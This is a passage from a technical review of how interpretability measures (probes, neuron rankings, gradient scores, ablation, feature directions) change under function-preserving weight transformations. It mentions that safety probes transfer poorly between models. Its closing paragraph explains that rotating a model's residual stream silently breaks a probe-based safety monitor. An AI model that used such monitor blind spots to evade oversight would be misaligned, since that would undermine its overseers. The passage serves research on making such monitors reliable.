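where $\bar x$ is the average of the $D$ components. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, like samples from a bell curve. A vector of 4,096 components with one value of 70 and the rest equal to 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 1,200. The model's values were far above 3, but fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation.

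Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so rounding error is not an important factor in its predictions. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It learned as well as the original, and its outliers appeared along the axes of the blocks' weights, not those of the stream. Adam was the remaining possible cause, but they did not train a model without it.

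In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model to write children's stories, using either Adam or gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam causes the high kurtosis.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a larger model, with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back.

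| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, eight times the training | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, eight times the training | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, so the model works about as well without them. But all five models in the table also had a modified architecture. Their normalisation used one gain for the whole stream, and their attention heads could give all positions a weight near zero. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but brought back a separate gain for each component, kurtosis rose to 380.9. This is not surprising, because separate gains single out the axes. Bringing back standard attention, in which each head's weights must add up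 to one, raised kurtosis to 323.0. That is harder to explain, because standard attention favours no axis of the stream. Something in the set-up besides Adam must therefore depend on the axes.

Whether the axes help Adam to learn is also unsettled. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. But rotations barely affected the performance of the models of Elhage and colleagues and of Kaul and colleagues, perhaps because the harm depends on which weights a rotation mixes. Singh proves that optimisers such as Muon respect rotations, so if Adam's rule is the main source of the outliers, transformers trained entirely with Muon should have fewer.

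### Axes that recur between language models

Outliers are unusually large components, but their size doesn't show that they carry anything of interest. A better test is whether separately trained models develop similar components. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the residual streams of 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each component in one model, they used training sentences to find the best-correlated component in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after a random rotation.

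The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences better, with average correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. For linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness or the pleasantness of a word, the original axes did better than random ones in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the property.

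The original axes are still far from the best available. A rotation fitted to the target gave higher correlations on new data in every comparison. For other models and linguistic properties, the gap between the fitted and original axes was much larger than the gap between the original and random axes. Most of what the models share therefore lies in directions that mix components. De Varda and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks.

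The advantage of the original axes comes mainly from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may transfer the tuning of feed-forward neurons to components of the residual stream. The neurons' own axes are special because of their activation function. The study did not compare optimisers, so the role of Adam is a conjecture.

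### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

The evidence so far comes from particular trained networks. Braun and colleagues took the opposite approach and described every two-layer linear network that fits a given data set as well as possible, whatever the training method. Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs, so that the hidden activity is $W_1X$, and let $USV^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition of the smallest linear map that solves the task. Then the incoming weights of every solution have the form

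$$W_1 = Q\sqrt S\,V^{\top} + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u.$$

The first term carries the input directions that matter for the answer, and $Q$ can be any matrix with independent columns. The matrix $P_i$ selects directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the answer, and $P_u$ selects directions that never occur in the data. $\Gamma_2$ is arbitrary, and $\Gamma_1$ is nearly arbitrary, provided that the outgoing weights can cancel any irrelevant activity mixed with the relevant part. For example, the neurons $a+b$ and $a-b$ in the earlier network sum to $2a$, so $b$ cancels.

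The similarity matrix is $X^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1X$. Since $Q$ and $\Gamma_1$ can be chosen almost freely, so can this matrix, and it need not reflect the task's structure. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

The freedom largely disappears if one also asks for small weights or small activity. Braun and colleagues prove that the similarity matrix is unique among solutions that minimise either of these sums:

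$$\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2.$$

Minimizing either sum leaves only a rotation of the hidden layer free, apart from weights on input directions absent from the data. But the two sums give different similarity matrices. Suppose a network must copy $a$ and $b$ to two outputs, and the training inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Minimizing the weights gives hidden vectors with squared lengths 4 and 1, and a participation ratio of 1.47, calculated from these lengths without subtracting means. Minimizing the activity and outgoing weights gives squared lengths 2 and 1, and a ratio of 1.8. The two sums agree if the input data are whitened.

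When the training inputs are linearly independent, minimising activity and outgoing weights gives the similarity matrix $(Y^{\top}Y)^{1/2}$, which depends only on the correct answers (the columns of $Y$). In a task that places items such as plants and animals in a hierarchy, this matrix reproduced the hierarchy. Minimising the weights instead gave a matrix that mixed the hierarchy with chance similarities between the input vectors.

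Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random along these sets of solutions. A readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the networks still solved the task. The agreement between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably among unrestricted solutions, even when the networks computed the same function, but stayed constant among minimum-norm solutions of one type.

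### Robustness to noise

Minimum-norm solutions can explain what real networks look like only if something pushes networks towards them. Good generalisation doesn't, because the error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which doesn't determine the hidden layer. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't either. Input noise $\xi$ adds $W_2W_1\xi$ to the output, so a smaller product makes the network more robust, whichever hidden layer produces it.

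Noise in the weights is different. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are random errors in the two weight matrices, the output becomes

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)x = W_2W_1x + W_2E_1x + E_2W_1x + E_2E_1x.$$

The outgoing weights multiply errors in the incoming weights, while the hidden activity multiplies errors in the outgoing weights. For independent errors of variance $s^2$ in every weight and a single output, the average squared error is

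$$s^2\left(\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\lVert W_2\rVert^2 + \overline{\lVert W_1x\rVert^2}\right) + \text{a constant},$$

with bars for averages over the inputs. Minimising this limits both the outgoing weights and the activity. The table applies the formula to networks with two hidden neurons that output $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are again independent with variance 1. It leaves out the constant, which is the same for all of them.

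| Hidden neurons | Readout | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10a$ and $b$ | $(0.2, 1)$ | $5s^2$ | $103.1s^2$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(2, 1)$ | $5s^2$ | $12s^2$ |
| $a$ and $a+b$ | $(1, 1)$ | $5s^2$ | $7s^2$ |
| $0.67(2a+b)$ and 0, the smallest weights | $(1.50, 0)$ | $5s^2$ | $6.7s^2$ |
| $0.80(2a+b)$ and 0, the most robust | $(1.26, 0)$ | $5s^2$ | $6.3s^2$ |

Braun and colleagues prove the general result that, with suitably scaled noise in the two sets of weights, the solutions that minimise $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ are exactly the most robust ones. A similarity matrix that reflects the task can therefore be a sign of robustness to errors in the weights, but not of good generalisation or of robustness to noisy inputs.

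The theorem shows what such robustness would select, but it doesn't show that training optimizes for robustness. Weight penalties and small starting weights push training in roughly that direction. Braun and colleagues describe the preference as a bias of particular training methods rather than a general principle.

### The same tests with 1,024 ReLU neurons

No comparable formula covers all solutions of a ReLU network, so Braun and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The resulting similarity matrix grouped the digits by class. They then altered one network's weights until its activity on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class stayed the same for every training image. Keeping the predicted classes is a looser requirement than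 keeping the function, because the scores behind the predictions could still change.

The changes in their main comparison did preserve the function exactly. They took eight trained networks and rescaled the neurons, added neurons that the next layer ignores, duplicated neurons, or gave the incoming weights random values in directions that never occur in the training images. Then they added noise.

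| Change to the trained network | With input noise | With weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled neurons | Same as the original | Worse |
| Added neurons with no outgoing weights | Same as the original | Worse |
| Duplicated neurons | Same as the original | Worse, but less so |
| Weights on directions absent from the data | Worse | Same as the original |

Duplicates were affected less because independent errors in the copies partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The results agree with the linear theory, including its claim that the kind of hidden layer a network has can't be determined from its test error. They don't show that the trained networks were the most robust possible, because the experiment compared them only with deliberately altered versions.

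### Statistics that each preference fixes

Activation functions and Adam favour particular axes, while weight penalties and robustness to weight noise favour particular sizes and angles. In the table, "fixes" means that a preference leaves only one possible value, apart from the order of the neurons, among the networks that the stated layer type allows by scaling or by invertible linear maps. Spare neurons and the special cases in earlier sections can allow more values.

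| Source of preference | Fixes | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Correlations, sparsity | Covariances, rank estimates, cosines |
| ReLU with a squared-weight penalty at its minimum | Covariances, rank estimates and cosines as well | Order of the neurons |
| Linear layer with a squared-weight penalty at its minimum | Covariance eigenvalues, rank estimates, cosines | Individual covariances, correlations, sparsity |
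| Linear layer with the greatest robustness to weight noise | The same, but with different values | Individual covariances, correlations, sparsity |
| Adam | No exact value, but makes large single components more likely in the residual stream | All the statistics, within the limits of the architecture |
| Generalisation or robustness to input noise, in a linear network | Nothing beyond the function itself | All the statistics, within the limits of the function |

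A statistic that the network's function does not determine can still be informative about training. For example, high kurtosis in the residual stream is a clue to the optimiser and the type of normalisation. In a linear network, a similarity matrix that follows the task suggests small weights or small activity. These inferences require knowing how the network was trained, because another optimiser or a weaker penalty could have produced the same predictions with a different value of the statistic.

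## Consequences for probes, neuron rankings and other interpretability methods

Interpretability methods use a network's hidden activity to explain what the network computes. If a function-preserving change alters a method's answer, that answer depends on how the weights express the function. A method that depends on particular axes and scales can still give consistent results in practice, because training favours certain ones. The numbers a method uses determine which function-preserving changes affect it.

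### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a text is toxic, from a layer's activation vectors. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new data, researchers usually conclude that the layer represents the property. A linear probe computes $w^{\top}h+\beta$ from an activation vector $h$.

When a change of weights turns $h$ into $\tilde h = Q(h-m)$, a probe with weights $\tilde w = Q^{-\top}w$ and bias $\tilde\beta = \beta + w^{\top}m$ gives

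$$\tilde w^{\top}\tilde h + \tilde\beta = w^{\top}Q^{-1}Q(h-m) + \beta + w^{\top}m = w^{\top}h+\beta.$$

Every linear probe on the old layer therefore has a counterpart on the new layer that makes the same prediction for every input, and the best achievable accuracy is the same.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* argues that every family of probes should have this property. It starts from the earlier theorem that an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the readouts have biases, connects the final hidden layers of two networks with equal output scores. Without biases, the exact conditions are that the activation vectors span all $d$ dimensions of the layer and that both readout matrices have rank $d$, which requires at least $d$ outputs. The proof is much like the one by Roeder and colleagues for models that output probabilities.

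Two such networks behave identically, so a family of probes meant to detect what the layer represents should work equally well on both. If a probe $f$ works on the first layer's activations $h$, and $g$ is the affine map from the first layer to the second, then $f\circ g^{-1}$ gives the same scores on the second layer. The family must contain that probe too, so it must be closed under invertible affine maps.

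Some families of probes fail this test. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each −1 or 1, the layer's two neurons output $a$ and $b$, and the probe may use only the product of the two neurons. The product is 1 when $a$ equals $b$ and −1 otherwise, so the probe can tell whether they are equal. After a 45° rotation, the product of the neurons is $(b^2-a^2)/2$, which is always zero, so the same kind of probe can no longer tell. A probe that may use all squares and products still can.

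An experiment with 20 random affine maps in 64 dimensions gave the same result. Full quadratic probes gave the same predictions to within about $10^{-11}$ after their coefficients were converted. But a probe restricted to the 50 terms that mattered most before the map had an average $R^2$ of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean.

The paper also considers families of probes that have finitely many free coefficients and contain all sums and multiples of their members. It proves that the only such families closed under affine maps are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the case of degree 1. The condition on sums excludes small neural networks of a fixed width. They are also closed under affine maps, because their first layer can absorb the map, but adding two of them generally requires a wider network.

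A set of probes doesn't need to be closed under all affine maps to suit a ReLU layer, because a probe that reads one neuron of the researcher's choice always has an equivalent single-neuron probe after the neurons are scaled and reordered. The paper acknowledges that middle layers may have different symmetries from the final layer.

Without the rank condition on the readouts, the next layer can ignore some of the activity, and even an unpenalised linear probe can then give different answers for networks with the same function. For example, a network with neurons $(a,0)$ and one with neurons $(a,b)$ both output $2a$ when the readout is $(2,0)$, but a probe can recover $b$ only from the second.

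### Weight penalties on probes

Most researchers fit probes with a penalty on squared weights, which breaks the invariance because the counterpart probe's weights, $Q^{-\top}w$, usually differ in length from $w$ unless $Q$ is a rotation.

A probe for $a+b$, fit with squared error and an L2 penalty of strength 1, gives different predictions on layers with neurons $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1. On the first layer the probe predicts $0.5a+0.5b$. On the second it predicts $0.99a+0.5b$, because the larger neuron needs only a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. For an input with $a=1$ and $b=-1.5$, the predictions have opposite signs, −0.25 and 0.24.

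Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general formula. With $\lambda_k$ for the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix and $v_k$ for the probe's weights on the whitened activity,

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

This is the preference for directions of large variance that penalised readouts showed earlier, and a function-preserving change that alters the eigenvalues alters it.

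A linear probe can still depend on scale when the penalty is set to zero. If the probe can separate the training examples perfectly, as it nearly always can when there are more neurons than examples, many probes fit equally well. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss then approaches the direction of the smallest $w$ that separates the classes by a fixed margin. The same formula applies to that choice, so the result depends on scale. The best fit an unpenalised probe can achieve is unaffected, but the fitted probe itself is unaffected only when the best fit is unique.

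Whitening the activity before fitting removes the dependence. All the eigenvalues become 1, and the only remaining freedom is a rotation, which does not change the penalty. Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation is enough for a ReLU layer but not for a linear layer, because the correlations between neurons remain.

Holstege and colleagues used whitening for another reason, to stop probes from relying on misleading features. In their simulated data, with 1,000 training examples, a large misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test. Ordinary logistic probes relied on this feature more than whitened probes did. When there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, the whitened probes were almost perfectly accurate on the test data.

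Whitening enlarges directions that hold mostly noise, which also affects probing results. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measured the share of a vision model's whitened activity that is predictable from the known factors behind an image. The share fell from 0.174 with 32 components to 0.009 with 768. The paper points out that this fall is not evidence against a linear representation, because three factors encoded exactly, with slight noise added, would score over 0.95 with three components and under 0.30 with 64. Holstege and colleagues therefore whiten with a covariance estimate that corrects the unreliable eigenvalues.

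### Neuron rankings

Researchers rank neurons by a score and keep the highest-scoring ones to shrink a network or find its important parts. One pruning method uses each neuron's variance as the score. If neuron $j$ hardly varies, the method replaces its output with its mean $\mu_j$ by deleting the neuron and adding $\mu_jW_{:,j}$ to the next layer's bias, where $W_{:,j}$ holds the neuron's outgoing weights.

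*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves that function-preserving changes can reorder a ranking of neurons by variance. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activity by $s$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ multiplies its variance by $s^2$. Using a separate factor for each neuron can put the neurons with nonzero variance in any order.

A better score follows from what the replacement does to the next layer. It changes the next layer's weighted sums by $W_{:,j}(\mu_j-h_j)$, and the average squared length of this change is

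$$v_j\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2,$$

where $v_j$ is the neuron's variance. Rescaling multiplies the first factor by $s^2$ and divides the second by $s^2$, so the score stays the same.

To measure the difference, Asiaee multiplied each unit in the last hidden layer of two image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then adjusted the readout weights to compensate. No output score changed by more than 0.00001. Asiaee used each ranking to select half the units to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. The table gives the number of units kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. This ratio would be about one third for two halves chosen at random.

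| Ranking | Small CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Size of weights | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Variance times squared outgoing norm | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After this rescaling, the variance ranking was no more consistent than a random choice, but it can still be a useful guide to the network as trained. Asiaee also swapped hidden values between inputs and checked how often the pruned and original networks then chose the same class. On the CIFAR-10 network with 75% of the units kept, the rates were 0.850 for the variance ranking and 0.858 for the invariant one, a difference within the variation between runs. Training had evidently left the neurons on similar enough scales for the variance ranking to work.

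Even the invariant score can rank neurons differently when the network's outputs stay the same. In a linear layer, mixing the neurons can reverse the ranking. The neurons $a$ and $b$ with readout $(2,1)$ score 4 and 1, while the neurons $a$ and $a+b$ with readout $(1,1)$ give the same output but score 1 and 2. Duplicating a neuron can change the ranking even in a ReLU layer. If two copies of a neuron each get half its outgoing weights, each copy has a quarter of the original score, so both may rank below a neuron that matters less than the original did.

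### Gradient scores

Other rankings use gradients, on the assumption that the loss is most sensitive to the weights of important parts. Researchers use gradient size to choose which attention heads to prune and where to put the parameters of a LoRA adapter. Some private training methods also use it to decide which examples' influence to limit.

When one multiplies a head's query weights by $c$ and divides its key weights by $c$, the gradient for the queries shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the gradient for the keys grows by the same factor. If the original gradients are $g_Q$ and $g_K$, the squared score of the head becomes

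$$S^2 = \frac{\lVert g_Q\rVert^2}{c^2} + c^2\lVert g_K\rVert^2.$$

A head's score has a minimum but no maximum, so choosing suitable factors can put the heads in any order. The intended lowest head is given any score it can have, and each following head gets a factor that makes its score larger than the last. Kim proves this for any number of heads, provided that none of the gradients is zero.

Kim then audited trained models, first rescaling the heads and confirming that the predictions were unchanged, then comparing the gradients and the decisions based on them. Each of the 66 audits below covered one layer of a text classifier and compared the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling.

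| Score for each head | Median share of the top three that stayed |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1/3 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 1 |
| Size of the gradient after equalising the two weight norms | 1 |
| Effect of removing the head | 1 |

The last three scores gave the same top three in every audit. The changes in the first score's ranking could greatly reduce accuracy after pruning. In the worst of 14 tests that pruned the lowest-ranked 15% of heads across a whole model, two versions of a film-review classifier made the same predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

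Tests with large rescalings overstate the problem for published models. The eight public models that Kim checked needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to equalise their query and key norms, or their value and output norms. But even the mildest rescalings in the study changed some choices, and one caused a gap of 17.89 percentage points after pruning. Some compression tools also rescale weights before rounding them, so a gradient ranking computed afterwards depends partly on the tool.

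Gradients of the loss with respect to the input depend only on the function the network computes, so they stay the same when neuron statistics change but the function doesn't. Multiplying a hidden neuron's activity by the gradient with respect to that activity gives a product that stays the same when the neuron is rescaled, but can change under a rotation or a shift.

### Ablation

Ablation switches off part of a network and measures the effect on the output. Zeroing neuron $j$ removes the term $W_{:,j}h_j$ from the next layer's weighted sums. Per-neuron scaling changes this term to $(W_{:,j}/s)(sh_j)$, which is the same vector, so the ablation has the same effect.

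Rotation does change it. If $\tilde h = Qh$, zeroing neuron $j$ of the new layer is equivalent to replacing the old activity $h$ with

$$h - q_j\,(q_j^{\top}h),$$

where $q_j$ is row $j$ of the rotation matrix $Q$, written as a column. This removes a direction that mixes the old neurons. The table shows the effect on four networks that output $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ have mean zero.

| Hidden neurons | Readout | Output with neuron 1 zeroed | Output with neuron 2 zeroed |
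|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $(2,1)$ | $b$ | $2a$ |
| $10a$ and $b$ | $(0.2,1)$ | $b$ | $2a$ |
| $a$ and $b$, rotated by 45° | $(2.12,-0.71)$ | $0.5a-0.5b$ | $1.5a+1.5b$ |
| $a+3$ and $b$ | $(2,1)$, with bias −6 | $b-6$ | $2a$ |

In the last row, a shift adds 3 to the neuron. The network's output is unchanged because the bias cancels the added 3, but zeroing the neuron removes the 3 and leaves the −6. In general, zeroing a neuron after a shift by $m_j$ is the same as setting the original neuron to $m_j$, so zero ablation in a linear layer can mean setting the neuron to any value.

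Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over the data instead. In the last row, it sets the first neuron to 3, and the output is $b$, as in the first row. A shift moves the neuron's values and their average by the same amount, so it doesn't change the result. Per-neuron scaling doesn't change the result either, but rotation can, because mean ablation removes the variation of one particular neuron.

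In a ReLU layer, changing the parameters generally can't shift a neuron's activation while keeping the network's outputs the same, so zero has a fixed meaning. Zero has no fixed meaning in a sigmoid layer, because a neuron's activation $h$ can be replaced with $1-h$ without changing the outputs, and zeroing the new neuron is equivalent to setting the original to 1. Attention heads can have the same problem. In standard attention, the weights on positions add up to one, so adding a fixed vector to every value vector adds the same vector to their weighted average. If the model has biases, the output bias can cancel this change. The effect of zeroing the head then depends on which vector was added, but the effect of replacing the head's output with its mean doesn't.

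In the residual stream, rotation is the risk for methods that delete single components. Sweeney proves that reordering and sign flips are the only rotations that turn every such deletion into another deletion of single components. After any other rotation, removing ten chosen components can become removing ten directions that mix components, which a list of component numbers cannot describe.

### Feature directions

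Many methods describe a concept as a direction in activation space. If the columns of $F$ are the directions and $\alpha$ holds each concept's strength for one input, then $h\approx F\alpha$. Cain notes that an invertible map $Q$ turns $F$ into $QF$ and the next weights $W$ into $WQ^{-1}$, so the product $WF$, which determines each concept's effect on the next layer, stays the same. But the inner products between directions change from $F^{\top}F$ to $F^{\top}Q^{\top}QF$. For example, the directions for $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular in the layer with neurons $(a,b)$, while in the equivalent layer with neurons $(a,a+b)$ they are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, at an angle of 45°.

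This matters for claims about superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The network's function does not determine how much these directions overlap in a linear layer, but it does in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, once we fix how the normalisation gains enter the weights. The changes of basis that leave the function the same are then rotations, which preserve angles.

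Vectors that researchers add to the activity transform differently from vectors they use to read it. A steering vector $f$, which changes the model's behaviour when added to a layer, must become $Qf$, and a probe's weights $w$ must become $Q^{-\top}w$, as shown above. The inner product $w^{\top}f$ then stays the same. The difference is easy to overlook because the two rules coincide for a rotation, where $Q^{-\top}=Q$.

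Using a probe's weights as a steering vector can have different effects on equivalent layers. A probe for $b$ has weights $(0,1)$ on the layer $(a,b)$, and adding those weights to the layer's activity raises the output $2a+b$ by 1. On the equivalent layer $(a,a+b)$ with readout $(1,1)$, the probe for $b$ has weights $(-1,1)$, and adding them leaves the output unchanged. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so we can't predict the effect of steering with its weights from its accuracy.

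The difference $\Delta$ between the average activation vectors of inputs with and without the property is a safer choice of steering vector, because it becomes $Q\Delta$, as required. For two equally common classes labelled −1 and 1, the unpenalised squared-error probe has weights $w = \tfrac12C^{-1}\Delta$. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves this for whitened activations, where $C=I$ and the probe points exactly along $\Delta$.

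A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes the strength of each direction from the activations, so it must be transformed like a probe. Its decoder holds the directions themselves, so it must be transformed like a steering vector. Sweeney proves that an autoencoder transformed together with the residual stream finds the same features with the same strengths. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, reordering the stream's coordinates and flipping signs moved almost all of a steering vector's ten largest components to new positions. When the vector was transformed along with the model, its effect stayed the same to within 0.00003.

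Models that compute different functions have no exact $Q$ between them, but a fitted map can still be useful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B, using a map fitted on unlabelled texts and only for the directions that the probes read. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.972 for sentiment and 0.926 for toxicity. For attempts to bypass a model's safety training, it was only 0.669, compared with 0.974 on Qwen. A probe moved this way therefore needs to be validated again for each property.

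### A practical test

One can test any method for this kind of dependence:

1. Choose changes that the architecture permits at the layer in question.
2. Apply them, and check that the outputs stay the same up to rounding.
3. Compute the measure again from the beginning, including any fitting, and note which decisions change.
4. Compare the change with the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

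Without the second step, a difference might mean that the function has changed. The fourth step shows whether the dependence is large enough to affect a conclusion. Karasan's test of parallel analysis followed much the same pattern, but used new random shuffles instead of new training runs.

The table shows which changes are worth trying. It assumes the layer allows the change, that everything is recomputed afterwards, and that the probe has a unique best fit and an unpenalised bias.

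| Method | Per-neuron scaling | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | Same | Same | Same |
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | Changes | Same | Same |
| Variance of a neuron | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Variance times squared outgoing norm | Same | Changes | Same |
| Size of the gradient for one neuron's weights | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Zeroing a neuron | Same | Changes | Changes |
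| Setting a neuron to its mean | Same | Changes | Same |
| Angle between two feature directions | Changes | Same | Same |
| Gradient with respect to the input | Same | Same | Same |

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) reports such an audit. The paper tracks a layer's covariance matrix, divided by its total variance, through training. Its main measure, tortuosity, is the length of the path the matrix takes divided by the distance between its start and end. The audit covered ten short training runs and applied the same change at every saved step, with the inverse in the readout. The output scores never changed by more than $6\times10^{-15}$.

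| Change to the layer | Path length | Distance from start to end | Tortuosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Reordering | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Rotation | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Scaling by factors from 0.5 to 2 | 2.595 | 0.937 | 2.772 |

Scaling changed the average tortuosity by 2.4%, and in single runs by between −1.5% and 7.1%. The paper's main experiment gives an estimate of seed noise for comparison. Its networks learned tasks that combine one, two, three or four input factors, and average tortuosity rose from 1.261 to 1.607, 1.838 and 2.049. The 95% confidence intervals, about 3% on either side, imply a standard deviation of 4% to 5% between single runs. Scaling therefore has a smaller effect than a new seed, and a much smaller one than the gaps of 11% or more between tasks. The conclusion that harder combinations lead to less direct paths should survive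 changes of this size.

Larger changes could matter more. If one neuron's activity were 1,000 times as large, the normalised covariance matrix would reflect almost only that neuron. The audit transformed the activity after the activation function, and at least one network in the paper uses tanh. A tanh layer's own weights permit only reordering and sign flips, so scaling its activity would require an extra linear layer before the readout. The audit is therefore stricter than necessary for a tanh network.

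Testing with a few random changes can reveal a dependence but can't prove that none exists. A proof is better where algebra can settle the question, as it does for most rows of the table of methods.

### Claims about a function and claims about an implementation

Whether a failed invariance test matters depends on the claim. "This head matters for what the model computes" is a claim about the function. If two sets of weights compute the same function but a score ranks the head first in one and last in the other, the score alone cannot support that claim. To do so, it must at least give the head the same rank whenever the function is the same.

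Invariance alone doesn't show that a score measures relevance, since a score that gives every neuron the value 7 is also invariant. A linear probe on the neurons $(a,b)$ recovers $b$ equally well after any invertible map, even if the readout is $(2,0)$ and the output never depends on $b$. In Kim's pruning tests, both versions of each model lost the same heads once the weight norms were equalised, but accuracy could still fall. When Asiaee pruned the last feed-forward block of a small vision transformer and then retrained the network, accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% for every ranking, and the best single result, 85.30%, came from choosing neurons at random. Showing that a part is relevant requires changing it and observing the effect on the output, using an intervention that itself passes the invariance test.

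Other claims concern one particular set of weights and don't need invariance. The clearest example is quantisation error, which the QuaRot results showed depends on rotation. Predicting it requires a measure that also changes with rotation, such as the size of the largest components. The axes that Adam favours are also a property of the trained weights, whether or not the function requires them.

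A measure can help predict how a network will respond to further training or to small changes in its weights without being a property of the function the network computes. Krishnagopal describes tortuosity as a property of the coordinates in which the network trained. Among networks that learned the same task, those with higher tortuosity changed more during 30 further epochs of training and when small random changes were made to their weights. The distance from start to end predicted neither result.

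Such a claim holds only while the weights keep the same form. If a company fits a penalised probe to one model and uses it as a safety monitor, the existence of equivalent networks doesn't make the monitor less accurate on that model. But if an engineer later rotates the residual stream to compress the model, the monitor will read the wrong directions until someone rotates the monitor's weights too, and nobody will be able to detect the change from the model's outputs.
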